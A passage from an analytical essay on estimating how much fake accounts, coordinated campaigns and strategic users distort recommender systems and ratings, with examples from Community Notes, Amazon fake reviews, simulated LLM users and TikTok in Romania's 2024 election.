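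These intervals cover only variation between runs of the same simulator, so more runs would narrow them without making the simulated users more realistic. Li and colleagues used one model of user behaviour for news, films and music, and they say it isn't calibrated to real people. When they replaced it with a model fitted to real news clicks, the increase for news under mixed ranking was 10.2 points instead of 8.5. The fitted model was only moderately good at predicting clicks, so it may not be more realistic than the original.

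The comparison also measures only the attack's total effect. A third set of runs could add the fake clicks while replaying the honest clicks from the clean runs, as in the middle column of the two-article table. The difference between those runs and the fully attacked ones would show how much of the damage came from honest users' responses.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues repeatedly retrained a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and films, testing nine promoted films separately. The attack had essentially no effect when there were at most 15% as many fake profiles as real ones, and very little at 20%. At 25%, it raised the promoted film's share of places by about 3.5 percentage points. If the lists had ten places, as in the main experiments, the film would have appeared on about a third of the lists. They warn against treating 25% as a general threshold,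 since they tried only one kind of fake profile and one retraining schedule.

Most recent attack studies still stop before honest users respond. Mao and colleagues, for example, scored their 2025 attack by how often the promoted item reached the target group's lists, and note that they did not study an end-to-end deployment. For Amazon books, ten fake accounts got a book onto 1.14% of the target group's lists. That effect could grow much larger if the people shown the book bought it, or disappear at the next retraining if they ignored it.

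The length of the simulation matters too. *The Like Trap* (2026) tested a five-stage attack in which simulated users' likes for earlier posts led the recommender to show them later ones. When one of the language models played the users, posts from the last stage appeared mainly after 100 rounds, so a test that stopped after 50 would have missed most of them.

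## Who counts as honest and which data count as clean

Most of these baselines assume that certain people are honest and that their data contain no earlier manipulation. Both assumptions affect the measured damage.

### Four definitions of honesty

In Van Roy and Yan's model, each user has a fixed opinion of every product, which is the rating they would give after inspecting it. Honest users are distinct people who report these opinions, and manipulators create the remaining accounts. This combines two definitions of honesty, sincere reporting and one account per person. Honesty could also mean not intending to influence what others see, or rating independently of other people.

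A program that opens a hundred accounts to praise one book fails all four tests. The following people are harder to classify:

- A fan adds a favourite singer's new song to her playlist, at a position she has agreed with other fans.
- A customer accepts payment for a review and writes what he really thinks.
- A listener enjoys a song but doesn't click "like", because she doesn't want her feed to fill up with similar songs.
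- A partisan rates fact-checks of his own side as unhelpful, because that is how they seem to him.

| | Sincere report | One account per person | No intent to influence others | Independent of other raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paid reviewer | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Listener | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partisan | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

The test of intent is unclear for the reviewer and the partisan because most people who review or rate things publicly hope that others will notice. Excluding everyone with that hope would leave very few reviews, but excluding only those who intend to mislead would make it a test of sincerity again.

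Sincere reviews can still give a false impression. Suppose 60% of a product's buyers like it, and 60 of its 100 unpaid reviews are positive. The maker then pays 50 repeat customers, 45 of whom like the product, to review it, and they all do so truthfully. The product now has 105 positive reviews out of 150, or 70%. Deleting false reviews wouldn't lower that figure, because all the reviews are sincere. Van Roy and Yan mention the option of using only purchase data, which probably come from honest users, but that wouldn't exclude these 50 customers, since they bought the product.

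### Users who train their own feeds

Listeners who withhold likes may be fairly typical. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to influence their future recommendations. They recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results.

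Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. The player chose songs at random, so clicks had no effect on what participants heard next, and only the instructions varied. About half of the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the others believed the researchers were studying the general public's taste. Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no new information.

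Participants told about likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. Expecting personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes per person, and 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song. The increase in likes and dislikes was 4.7 among people who often used music services and 1.5 among the others, so the effect may be strongest among the people who supply the most data.

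A person who rates more songs may be expressing more real opinions, so these counts don't show that anyone was insincere. The evidence of insincerity comes from a survey after the experiment. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed. About 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour on real platforms, but this figure is very rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions, and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

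Strategic likes can mislead a recommender as much as fake ones do. Suppose 40 of 100 listeners like a song, and ten of the others click "like" only to get more music in the same genre. The share of likes rises from 40% to 50%. If those ten had been sincere and a manipulator had added ten fake accounts instead, the share would have been 50 out of 110, or about 45%. The strategic likes move the share further because they replace sincere ratings instead of adding to them.

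Some participants also kept several accounts, for example so that links from friends wouldn't affect their recommendations. A rule of one account per person would count them as manipulators, although they were only trying to keep their own feeds separate.

Strategic behaviour is also a problem for baselines from old logs. If an operator announces that likes now matter more than listening time, honest users may click "like" far more often. An analyst comparing the new data with last month's could mistake that increase for an attack. A researcher who tests a new defence on the old log has the same problem, because the people in the log were responding to a different algorithm.

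### A fan campaign and a set of fake accounts

Fans can also coordinate to influence what other people hear. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated such a campaign to estimate how much a small group could achieve. They treated each playlist in a public set of a million Spotify playlists as a person and randomly selected some to join the campaign.

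Every member added the same new song to their playlist and made no other change. The researchers then trained a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had used for recommendations. They gave the model the first one to ten songs of each of 10,000 other playlists and counted how often it recommended the new song.

In one strategy, members placed the song immediately after the rarest song in their playlist. Few other playlists show what should follow a rare song, so a single addition can have a large effect. The table compares this strategy with random placement, using percentages calculated from the averages that Baumann and Mendler-Dünner report.

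| Playlists in the campaign | Test playlists that got the song, random placement | Test playlists that got the song, placed after the rarest song |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 | 0% | 0.46% |
| About 1,000 | 0.34% | 1.64% |
| About 2,000 | 0.86% | 2.15% |

When 200 members coordinated, the song went from no recommendations to being recommended for about 46 test playlists. Members would need to know which songs are rare across the whole service, but they could estimate this from public data. In a campaign covering 1% of playlists, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner estimated rarity from stream counts on Spotify's website and got over 85% of the effect they got with full information.

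The campaign hardly reduced the accuracy of the recommendations, and the harm to other musicians was spread over songs at every level of popularity. These are reasons to consider it less harmful than a typical attack, but they don't make it honest. A record label with 200 accounts could add the same song to the same playlists, and the recommender would receive identical data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person with many playlists, or an artist who is already famous, could use their methods.

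The measured effect also depends on what the fans would have done otherwise. If they wouldn't have added the song at all, a 1,000-member campaign accounts for recommendations of the song on 1.64% of test playlists. If they would have added it anyway, at random positions, coordination accounts for only 1.30 percentage points of that. Real campaigns might achieve more or less than the simulated one, because fans have more similar tastes than people chosen at random, and some would forget to take part or put the song in the wrong place.

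### Biased raters and saboteurs on Community Notes

Partisan raters have received particular attention in research on Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate those notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system doesn't make personal recommendations, but it uses a form of collaborative filtering to decide which notes everyone will see. It models each rating as

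rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Both positions are on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. If a note appeals to only one side, the last term accounts for most of its support, and its helpfulness score stays low. X displays a note if its score is above about 0.40 and it passes several other checks.

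Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes with known values for every term in the formula, and generated ratings from those values with some randomness. They matched the mix of positive and negative ratings, and the distribution of ratings across raters and notes, to real data from X. They then ran X's published algorithm on the simulated ratings and compared its decisions with the correct ones, which they determined from the known values.

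This baseline counts mistakes caused by honest raters as well as those caused by manipulators. The simulated manipulators rated unhelpful notes like everyone else, but when a note was good enough to publish, they swapped their probabilities of rating it helpful and unhelpful. The table shows how often the system failed to publish helpful notes. The first row comes from a smaller simulation with 2,000 raters and 2,000 notes.

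| Raters | Helpful notes not published |
|---|---|
| All honest, everyone rates every note | 1.3% |
| All honest, realistic number of ratings | About 30–40% at best |
| All honest, large differences in leniency | Over 80% |
| About 12% manipulators, acting independently | 100% |
| About 20% manipulators, targeting one side's notes | 100% of targeted notes |

Honest raters who differ greatly in leniency can suppress almost as many helpful notes as a determined group of saboteurs. Bias also makes sabotage easier. Between 5% and 19% of raters had to be coordinated manipulators to suppress 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whose notes they chose to rate.

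A targeted attack leaves one distinctive sign. With more than 20% manipulators, the share of targeted notes that the system published fell from about 20% to about 1%, while the share of other notes published hardly changed. To use this sign, an operator has to know which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's own estimates of this can be inaccurate.

The simulation may overstate the power of manipulators, because its simulated manipulators know exactly which notes are helpful. It may also make the algorithm look better than it is, because its honest raters follow the same formula that the algorithm assumes, with a single political dimension.

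X's algorithm counts raters as reliable if they agree with its final decisions at least two-thirds of the time, and it discards everyone else's ratings. In the simulation, this filter removed most manipulators as long as they made up less than about 12% of raters. Above that share, manipulators influenced the decisions so much that they no longer appeared to disagree with the results.

Rewarding agreement can also change the ratings that honest people give. In September 2022, X began deciding who could write notes based partly on whether their past ratings had matched the system's decisions. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the political scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained in the minority moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 users active before and after the change, the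 correlation between their ratings and their political agreement with a note fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. Their evidence is suggestive, but Elon Musk bought the company a few weeks after the new rule came in, which could also have affected who rated notes and how. If their interpretation is right, the rule leads raters who sincerely hold minority opinions to hide them, and data collected under it are a poor record of what honest users think.

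One proposal is to give more weight to people whose ratings are consistent, even if they often disagree with the majority. The system would predict each person's ratings from a formula and trust people whose ratings differ from the predictions by a steady amount. This would protect a consistent partisan, but it could also protect a careful manipulator.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe such a manipulator in *Gaming Consensus*. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes. The team simulated 100 fake accounts. Before attacking anything, each account rated 100 existing notes, giving each note the rating that the formula predicted for a person at a chosen political position. The accounts ended up spread across much of the political scale, so an attacker could have accounts from both sides approve the same note and make it appear to have broad support.

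The preparatory ratings are the same ones that sincere people with those views would have given, so a system that rewarded consistency would probably trust these accounts. Testing each rating separately for sincerity would also miss most of the attack, because ten accounts would give 1,000 ordinary ratings and only ten dishonest ones.

Selvam and colleagues then calculated how many extra ratings would push real notes over the display threshold, assuming existing ratings stayed the same. Among recent notes with scores below the median, 7.0% needed fewer than ten extra ratings. The figure rises to 10.7% if attackers can place accounts anywhere on the scale from −1 to 1, but the simulated accounts reached only −0.4 to 0.4. Ten accounts would cost about $30 a month in prepaid phone plans. These percentages cover only the central formula, not X's other safeguards.

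They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, the opposite of what an honest partisan intended. Suppose all the existing raters are at −0.5 on the political scale and approve of a note. If someone at −1 then rejects it, the algorithm may fit a trend in which support increases towards the other side, and so raise its estimate of support at the centre.

X now checks some notes' scores against ratings it requested from contributors. If the score from these ratings differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so if X asked 1% of accounts about each note, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. The requested ratings are a useful baseline for detecting people who seek out a particular note, but they contain the ordinary biases of whoever answers.

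Even without fake accounts, a few people can have a large influence. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the most active 10% of Community Notes raters supplied 61.5% of all ratings, and the top 1% supplied 23.1%. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), the most active raters tend to be the most politically polarised. One of X's safeguards recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, whether or not they are sincere.

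### Adding fakes to data that already contain some

When Selvam and colleagues keep the existing ratings fixed, they measure only the effect of new manipulation. Some of those ratings may have come from earlier manipulators, as in any experiment that adds fake profiles to a public dataset.

For a linear algorithm, we can calculate how much this earlier manipulation could matter. Let T be the truly honest profiles and Y the supposedly clean data, in which a share s of profiles is already fake. An experimenter adds more fakes, Z, which make up a share r of the combined data. Linearity then implies the following for any complete set of ratings x.

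1. The supposedly clean system gives x at least 1 − s times the probability that a truly clean one would, so P(x | Y) ≥ (1 − s) × P(x | T).
2. The attacked system gives x at least 1 − r times the probability that the supposedly clean one does, so P(x | Y, Z) ≥ (1 − r) × P(x | Y).
3. Together, these give P(x | Y, Z) ≥ (1 − r) × (1 − s) × P(x | T).

The rest of Van Roy and Yan's proof works as before. Compared with a truly clean system, the KL distortion over n products is at most

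(1/n) × ln{1/[(1 − r)(1 − s)]}

If r and s are both 10%, the limit on total distortion is 0.21, twice the limit of 0.105 for the step the experimenter measures. The table shows the effect of other values of s when the experimenter adds 10%. The last column gives the number of ratings needed to guarantee an RMS distortion below 0.05.

| Fakes already in the "clean" data | Fakes in the combined data | Limit on total KL distortion | Ratings needed |
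|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.105 | 22 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 0.115 | 24 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 0.157 | 32 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.211 | 43 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.329 | 66 |

An operator can avoid the problem by using the second column as the fake share in the original theorem, instead of counting only the fakes that an experimenter added or only those from the latest attack.

An experiment can understate the actual distortion by much more than a factor of two. In the earlier example, each product has a 0.9 chance of a like in honest data and a 0.1 chance in fake data. Suppose the data treated as clean already contain 10% of these fakes, and the experimenter adds another 10% of the same kind.

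| | Against the supposedly clean data | Against truly clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the first prediction | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Total KL distortion over a very long history | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The second row differs by a factor of seven because the contaminated data also change the simulated honest user. One in ten simulated users now has the tastes of a fake profile. The new fake profiles improve the predictions for these users, which partly hides the damage to everyone else.

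Contamination can also make a helpful change look like damage. In this example, the existing fakes have lowered the first prediction from 0.90 to 0.82. If the experimenter adds 10% of profiles that like everything, the prediction rises to 0.84. The experiment records this rise as a distortion, although it brings the prediction closer to the clean value of 0.90.

The value of s depends on the fake accounts an operator has missed, so the operator can't work it out just by counting the ones it has removed. Suppose a site had 100,000 accounts and removed 4,000 fakes. If its detector catches 80% of fakes, 1,000 remain, or about 1% of the accounts left. If it catches half, 4,000 remain, or about 4%. If it catches 20%, 16,000 remain, or about 17%. To estimate the detector's success rate, the operator needs some accounts whose true status it knows from another source, such as an investigation of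 the people behind them.

Even a perfect investigation wouldn't settle whether fans and partisans count as honest. The theorem for linear algorithms holds for any division of the accounts into honest and manipulated ones, so it can be applied without settling that question. Suppose 5% of a site's accounts are automated and another 10% belong to a fan campaign. If only the automated accounts count as manipulators, the limit on total KL distortion is 0.051, and 11 ratings are enough to guarantee an RMS distortion below 0.05. If the fans count as well, the limit is 0.163 and the guarantee requires 33 ratings. The operator can report both results and say which accounts were counted as honest in each case.

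## Estimating the world without the attack from simulated users and live platforms

An operator who has decided which accounts to count as honest still has to estimate what their owners would have done without the attack. Old logs record how people behaved under one set of recommendations, and Van Roy and Yan's proofs assume that users follow the algorithm's predictions. Researchers can instead build artificial users and run them through the system with and without the attack, or look on a real platform for people and products that the attack did not reach.

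### Building and fitting a simulated user

A simulator needs a population of users with different tastes, a rule for how they respond to what they see, and a record that changes after each response. Researchers fit the response rule by choosing the parameter values that make the clicks in a real log most probable, then check its predictions on days or people they left out of the fit.

One simple rule is that the chance of a click equals the attention people give to a position multiplied by the appeal of the film in it. Suppose a site showed a film to 1,000 people in first place and to 1,000 similar people in fifth. If 200 clicked on it in first place and 80 in fifth, fifth place gets 40% as much attention as first. Another film, shown only in fifth place, got 60 clicks from 1,000 people. The rule predicts 150 clicks for it in first place, so if fake accounts lift it there, the simulated effect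 is 90 extra clicks per thousand visitors.

Nobody in the log saw that film in first place, so the prediction depends entirely on the rule. The site may also have shown the film only to people it expected to be interested. If everyone else is half as likely to click on it, first place would bring 75 clicks per thousand from them instead of 150. Promotion attacks show items to people who would not otherwise have seen them, and a log has the least data on how those people would respond.

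### Language-model agents as users

Some researchers replace the fitted rule with a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to choose each action. A typical session runs as follows.

1. The researcher turns a real person's past ratings or purchases into a written profile.
2. The program gives the model this profile and a page of recommendations.
3. The model chooses an action, such as clicking on an item, rating it, turning the page or leaving.
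4. The program adds the action to the agent's memory and shows it the next page.

Most existing simulators build their profiles from real interaction data, according to *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of the field. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) describes a more elaborate simulator whose agents also look at images, move between several kinds of page and become fatigued.

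A researcher can measure an attack by running the same simulated users on a clean and an attacked version of the system. *The Like Trap* used language models as simulated users to trace a staged attack over many rounds. The accuracy of such a measurement depends on how closely the simulated users resemble people, which several recent studies have tested without staging an attack.

*AlignUSER* (2026) compared agents with real online shoppers. It trained its own agents on an additional task intended to make them consider how a person would behave in alternative situations. The last column gives the difference between each method's purchase rate and the real shoppers' rate.

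| Method | Pages per session | Purchase-rate gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 5.3 | – |
| Random actions | 2.4 | 22.8 |
| RecAgent | 3.5 | 16.3 |
| Agent4Rec | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| SimUSER | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| AlignUSER | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| AlignUSER+ | 5.1 | 2.1 |

The older agents left too early and bought at the wrong rate, while the newest came close to human behaviour on both measures. *AlignUSER* also reports higher scores for human-like behaviour, but those scores came from another language model, GPT-4o. The page counts and purchase rates are firmer evidence because they were compared with those of people.

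Even a perfect match on these averages would not show that agents respond to manipulation as people do. In an invented example, half of all shoppers see fake reviews.

| | Purchase rate without fake reviews | With fake reviews | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Agents of type A | 12% | 12% | 0 points |
| Agents of type B | 20% | 24% | 4 points |

Type A matches the real average of 12% but shows no effect from the attack. Type B buys far too much, but the error is the same in both columns, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A researcher who wants a baseline for an attack should therefore test whether agents reproduce differences between conditions.

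*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It checked its agents against held-out ratings and real shopping sessions, and also compared their behaviour with the results of past A/B tests of food recommendations, in which a live service had randomly given users one of two versions. Agents that can predict which version people preferred have reproduced at least one kind of difference, but they may need other abilities, such as suspicion, to respond to fake reviews and false popularity as people do.

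Simulated users may respond too strongly to popularity. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for language-model agents, and found that popularity and network structure influenced the agents more than individual taste did. If simulated honest users also respond to popularity more than people do, a few fake clicks will appear to do more damage than they would among real users. An agent with a detailed profile of a real person might behave differently.

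According to the same paper, unidentified agents on ordinary platforms could lower the measured accuracy of personalised systems. Researchers may therefore need to check future logs for agents before treating the logs as records of human behaviour.

### When the simulator and the recommender share an error

A simulator fitted to the recommender's own log can repeat the recommender's mistakes. For example, 80% of the people who rated an obscure horror film might have liked it because only horror fans had watched it, while 40% of other viewers would like it. Suppose a manipulator gets the film onto the lists of 1,000 of these other viewers, where it replaces a film that 60% of them would have liked.

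| | Like the film they would have seen | Like the promoted film | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated viewers | 600 | 800 | 200 more satisfied |
| Real viewers | 600 | 400 | 200 fewer satisfied |

The simulator measures the harm as a benefit. If the site showed the film to people chosen at random, their ratings would reveal the error, because not all of them would be horror fans.

Language models create other sources of shared error. A model's training data may include the same reviews of a film that shaped the film's ratings, or it may include a public dataset. If the researcher uses one model for both the recommender and the simulated users, the users will also tend to find the recommender's reasoning convincing.

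Some simulators tell the simulated user which item the recommender is supposed to find. *Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent* (2025), for example, includes this target item in the simulated user's prompt. This makes it easy to check whether the recommender finds the item, though the paper acknowledges a gap between its simulator and real users. Such a simulator would be a poor choice for measuring an attack, because a user who already knows the right item is hard to mislead.

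Evidence from people outside the log reduces the risk. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) criticises existing simulations for lacking data from diverse human participants, and bases its own on a study of real users. Such a study costs more than reusing a public dataset, which reduces the cost advantage that makes simulation attractive.

### Randomised holdouts

On a live platform, an operator can create a holdout, a random group of users who don't receive something that everyone else does. Because the operator can't single out fake accounts it hasn't found, it can rank items for the holdout without the data it trusts least, such as ratings from accounts less than a month old. The difference between the two groups' recommendations estimates the effect of using all those ratings, including the ones from honest new users.

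Random selection makes the groups alike except for chance differences. The method also assumes that neither group affects the other, which is often false when everyone's clicks train the same system. Suppose a promoted film would appear on 2% of lists without an attack, and the attack raises this to 12% outside the holdout. Some of those users click on the film, the system learns from their clicks, and the film spreads to 7% of lists in the holdout. The operator then measures an effect of 5 percentage points, when the true effect is 10.

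Training a separate system on only the holdout's clicks would prevent this leak, but a system that learns from 5% of users will differ from the main one even without an attack. A fairer comparison uses two groups of equal size, each with its own system, and includes the suspect ratings in only one system.

Researchers can also build an imitation shop and control who sees fake reviews. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to different versions of a site resembling Amazon. Participants chose among five products at the same price, one of which was better than the rest and one worse. Because the researchers knew each product's quality, they could identify bad choices without asking anyone to rate the products. This kind of experiment isolates how shoppers react to a page, but it leaves out how a real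 platform's rankings would change in response to shoppers' choices.

### Changes relative to a control group

Most investigators arrive after the attack, so they cannot run a randomised experiment. They often use difference-in-differences instead, which compares the change in a group the attack affected with the change in a group it did not. For example, if a seller buys fake reviews for a lamp, a similar lamp can serve as the control.

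| | Weekly sales before | Weekly sales after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp with fake reviews | 200 | 230 | +30 |
| Similar lamp | 180 | 140 | −40 |

A plain before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 30 sales. But the similar lamp lost 40, perhaps because the days were getting longer. If the promoted lamp would also have lost 40 without the fake reviews, it would have sold 160, and the effect is 230 − 160, or 70 sales.

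The parallel-trends assumption is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the attack. Data from before the attack can make this more believable but cannot prove it, because the groups might have diverged even without the attack. The estimate also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. If the promoted lamp's sales had fallen by 22%, as the similar lamp's did, they would have been about 156, giving an effect of 74.

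The attack also must not affect the control. If 10 of the control's 40 lost sales went to the promoted lamp, the ordinary decline was only 30 and the true effect is 60. Competing products are likely to lose sales to the attacker because they share the same customers, which is also why they make attractive controls.

### Deleting detected fakes and recalculating

An operator can also delete the fake activity it has found and recalculate the scores or rankings. This assumes both that its detector is right and that honest people would have left the same data without the fakes. The second assumption is doubtful whenever people respond to rankings.

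Take a product with 60 honest reviews that average 4 stars and 40 fake ones that give it 5. Its displayed average is 4.40.

| Reviews deleted | New average | Apparent effect of the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 fakes | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| 30 of the fakes | 4.14 | 0.26 |
| All 40 fakes and 10 honest five-star reviews | 3.80 | 0.60 |

A cautious detector makes the attack look smaller, and an aggressive one can make it look larger.

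### Amazon's market for fake reviews

Sellers on Amazon advertised for fake reviewers in private Facebook groups, which gave researchers unusually good evidence of manipulation. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021; final version in *Marketing Science*, 2022) describes about 23 such groups a day, averaging about 16,000 members each. Sellers typically refunded the price of a product after the buyer had posted a five-star review, and for about 15% of products they also paid a commission.

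Research assistants picked posts from these groups roughly at random, then used the sellers' search terms to find the products on Amazon. They identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. He et al. dated each campaign from the earliest Facebook post to the last one they saw. These dates are approximate, since ratings often began to rise two weeks before the first post.

For comparison, they used 2,714 competing products, generally the two that had appeared most often on the same search pages as each promoted product. They had not seen the sellers of these products buying reviews, though some may have done so elsewhere. The table gives the changes during the campaigns, after allowing for lasting differences between products and for changes that affected all products in a given week. The percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. Lower rank numbers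 mean higher sales or a better place in search results.

| | First two weeks | Next two weeks or so |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly rating | +0.11 stars | +0.03 stars (could be chance) |
| Reviews per week | +56% | +38% |
| Sales-rank number | −23% | −22% |
| Search-position number | −34% | −35% |

Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. Some of those extra sales were to the paid reviewers. Many sellers cut prices or bought advertising at the same time, and they tended to start campaigns after their sales had been falling. He and colleagues therefore don't treat these changes as the effect of the reviews.

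The gains in ratings and sales did not last. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account of the study by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, reports that the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 in the eight weeks after campaigns ended. Sales also fell, although the products kept most of their improved search position for at least two months.

Ratings fell partly because the fake five-star reviews stopped arriving. But they ended below their pre-campaign level of about 4.3, and one-star reviews became more common. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when the campaign began, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months after it ended. He and colleagues conclude that most of these sellers were promoting poor products, but accept that some customers may instead have given one star to correct a rating they considered inflated.

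To isolate the effect on sales, the researchers used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who happened to start campaigns around then had the same motive as other sellers but kept fewer of the reviews they had paid for. The researchers used 74 of these sellers' products as controls for 1,307 products whose campaigns began at other times. The next table applies the resulting estimates to products with an initial sales rank of 10,000.

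| Products | Rank before the campaign | Rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign began around the purge | 10,000 | 12,190 |
| Campaign began at another time | 10,000 | 8,380 |

Without the fake reviews, a product in the second row would have been expected to fall to rank 12,190 as well. Its actual rank number is 31% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 45%. He and colleagues report the reduction as 45.5% in their text, but that is how much higher the number would have been without the reviews. In their shorter account, they report an "overall effect" of about 16%, the change from 10,000 to 8,380. This before-and-after figure omits the decline that the control group was used to measure.

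Using failed campaigns as controls addresses several problems. Sellers in both groups wanted fake reviews and presumably paid people to buy their products, so the effects of those purchases should largely cancel out. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in changes to prices, coupons or advertising.

With only 74 controls, however, a difference in earlier trends would be hard to detect. The control products were also older and had more reviews, with an average of 235 against 110 in the other group. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching similar products. Lockdowns were changing what people bought in March 2020, which could have affected the groups differently. But when the researchers pretended that the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

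The study also gives reason to be cautious about recalculation. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the promoted products' reviews, but half of those deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, when most campaigns were over. Keeping only reviews from confirmed buyers would not have helped either, because Amazon had marked 98% of the deleted reviews as verified purchases, compared with 96% of those that remained.

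Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) later combined field data of this kind with a simulation in *Misinformation and Mistrust*. They built a model of demand from data on products whose sellers bought fake reviews and from a survey that paid shoppers to report how common they thought fakes were. They then used the model to simulate stricter enforcement. They found that fake reviews harm consumers, mainly by leading them to worse products, and move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones.

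"Amazon without fake reviews" can mean two markets with different sales, depending on whether shoppers know the fakes are gone. If Amazon removes every fake quietly, shoppers who still expect fakes will keep discounting good ratings, whereas honest ratings regain their influence if shoppers know about the removal. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the model implies that quiet removal is the worst policy for the platform's short-run revenue.

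### TikTok and Romania's 2024 election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent little known a few weeks earlier, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December. Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, notes that the court relied partly on intelligence findings about Russian influence operations. Many people attributed Georgescu's rise to TikTok, whose recommender chooses most of what its users watch.

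TikTok's reports are evidence that groups of accounts acted together. *TikTok reports intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania* (bne IntelliNews) lists two networks found in November, one of 78 accounts promoting Georgescu and one of 12 promoting a rival, Mircea Geoană. In December, TikTok found a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that promoted Georgescu and the party AUR. InfoRadar (2025), published by Romania's Defence Ministry, notes that TikTok removed this network only after the first round. The removal date doesn't show how much of the network's activity came before the vote.

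Who organised the accounts is less clear. In February 2026, the US House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) announced an interim staff report based on companies' internal documents. According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, that report quotes TikTok telling the authorities it had no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the 27,217 accounts in TikTok's disclosures, unless TikTok made the statement before finding them or was distinguishing a commercial seller from Georgescu's campaign. Veridica's *FAKE NEWS* stresses that committee staff wrote the report and that it is provisional.

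None of this measures how many more people saw Georgescu because of the fake accounts. The largest network had 70,800 followers in total, or fewer than three per account, according to VSquare, an investigative news site. TikTok's Romanian audience is about nine million, according to another VSquare article. Even if every follower had been a different, genuine Romanian, they would have made up less than 1% of that audience. The accounts could have had a large effect only in some other way, such as through comments that led the recommender to show Georgescu's videos to more people.

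DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) documents rising engagement before the vote, which fits that explanation but also fits a candidate who was becoming popular for other reasons. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes preliminary evidence of undisclosed payments to influencers and of gifts during livestreams, alongside the fake engagement. Removing only the fake accounts would leave the influencers' videos in place, so researchers have to specify which parts of the campaign their estimate removes.

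Engagement is a poor guide to votes. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* examined TikTok accounts during the 2025 rerun. Accounts linked to George Simion drew about four times as much engagement on average as those linked to Nicușor Dan, who beat him with 53.8% of the vote. According to the study, much of the engagement it counted may have been fake.

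On 17 December 2024, the European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) announced an investigation into TikTok's suspected failure to assess and reduce risks to elections. Nearly two years later, a Commission spokesman said that the investigation was still under way and included possible manipulation of the recommender, as Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports. Lefterescu's *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE* (2026), published on 10 November 2026, mentions no decision. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 November, but Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026) shows that they concern repetitive feeds and mental health.

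The data for a better estimate may still exist. European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts* reports that the Commission ordered TikTok on 5 December 2024 to preserve data related to election risks. If those data include individual comments and views, an investigator could compare how views changed on Georgescu videos after the removed accounts commented on them with how views changed over the same period on similar videos without those comments. This would estimate the extra views only if the two sets of videos would have drawn similar audiences without the comments. If the operator of the fake accounts chose videos that were already gaining views quickly, the comments would look far more effective than they were.
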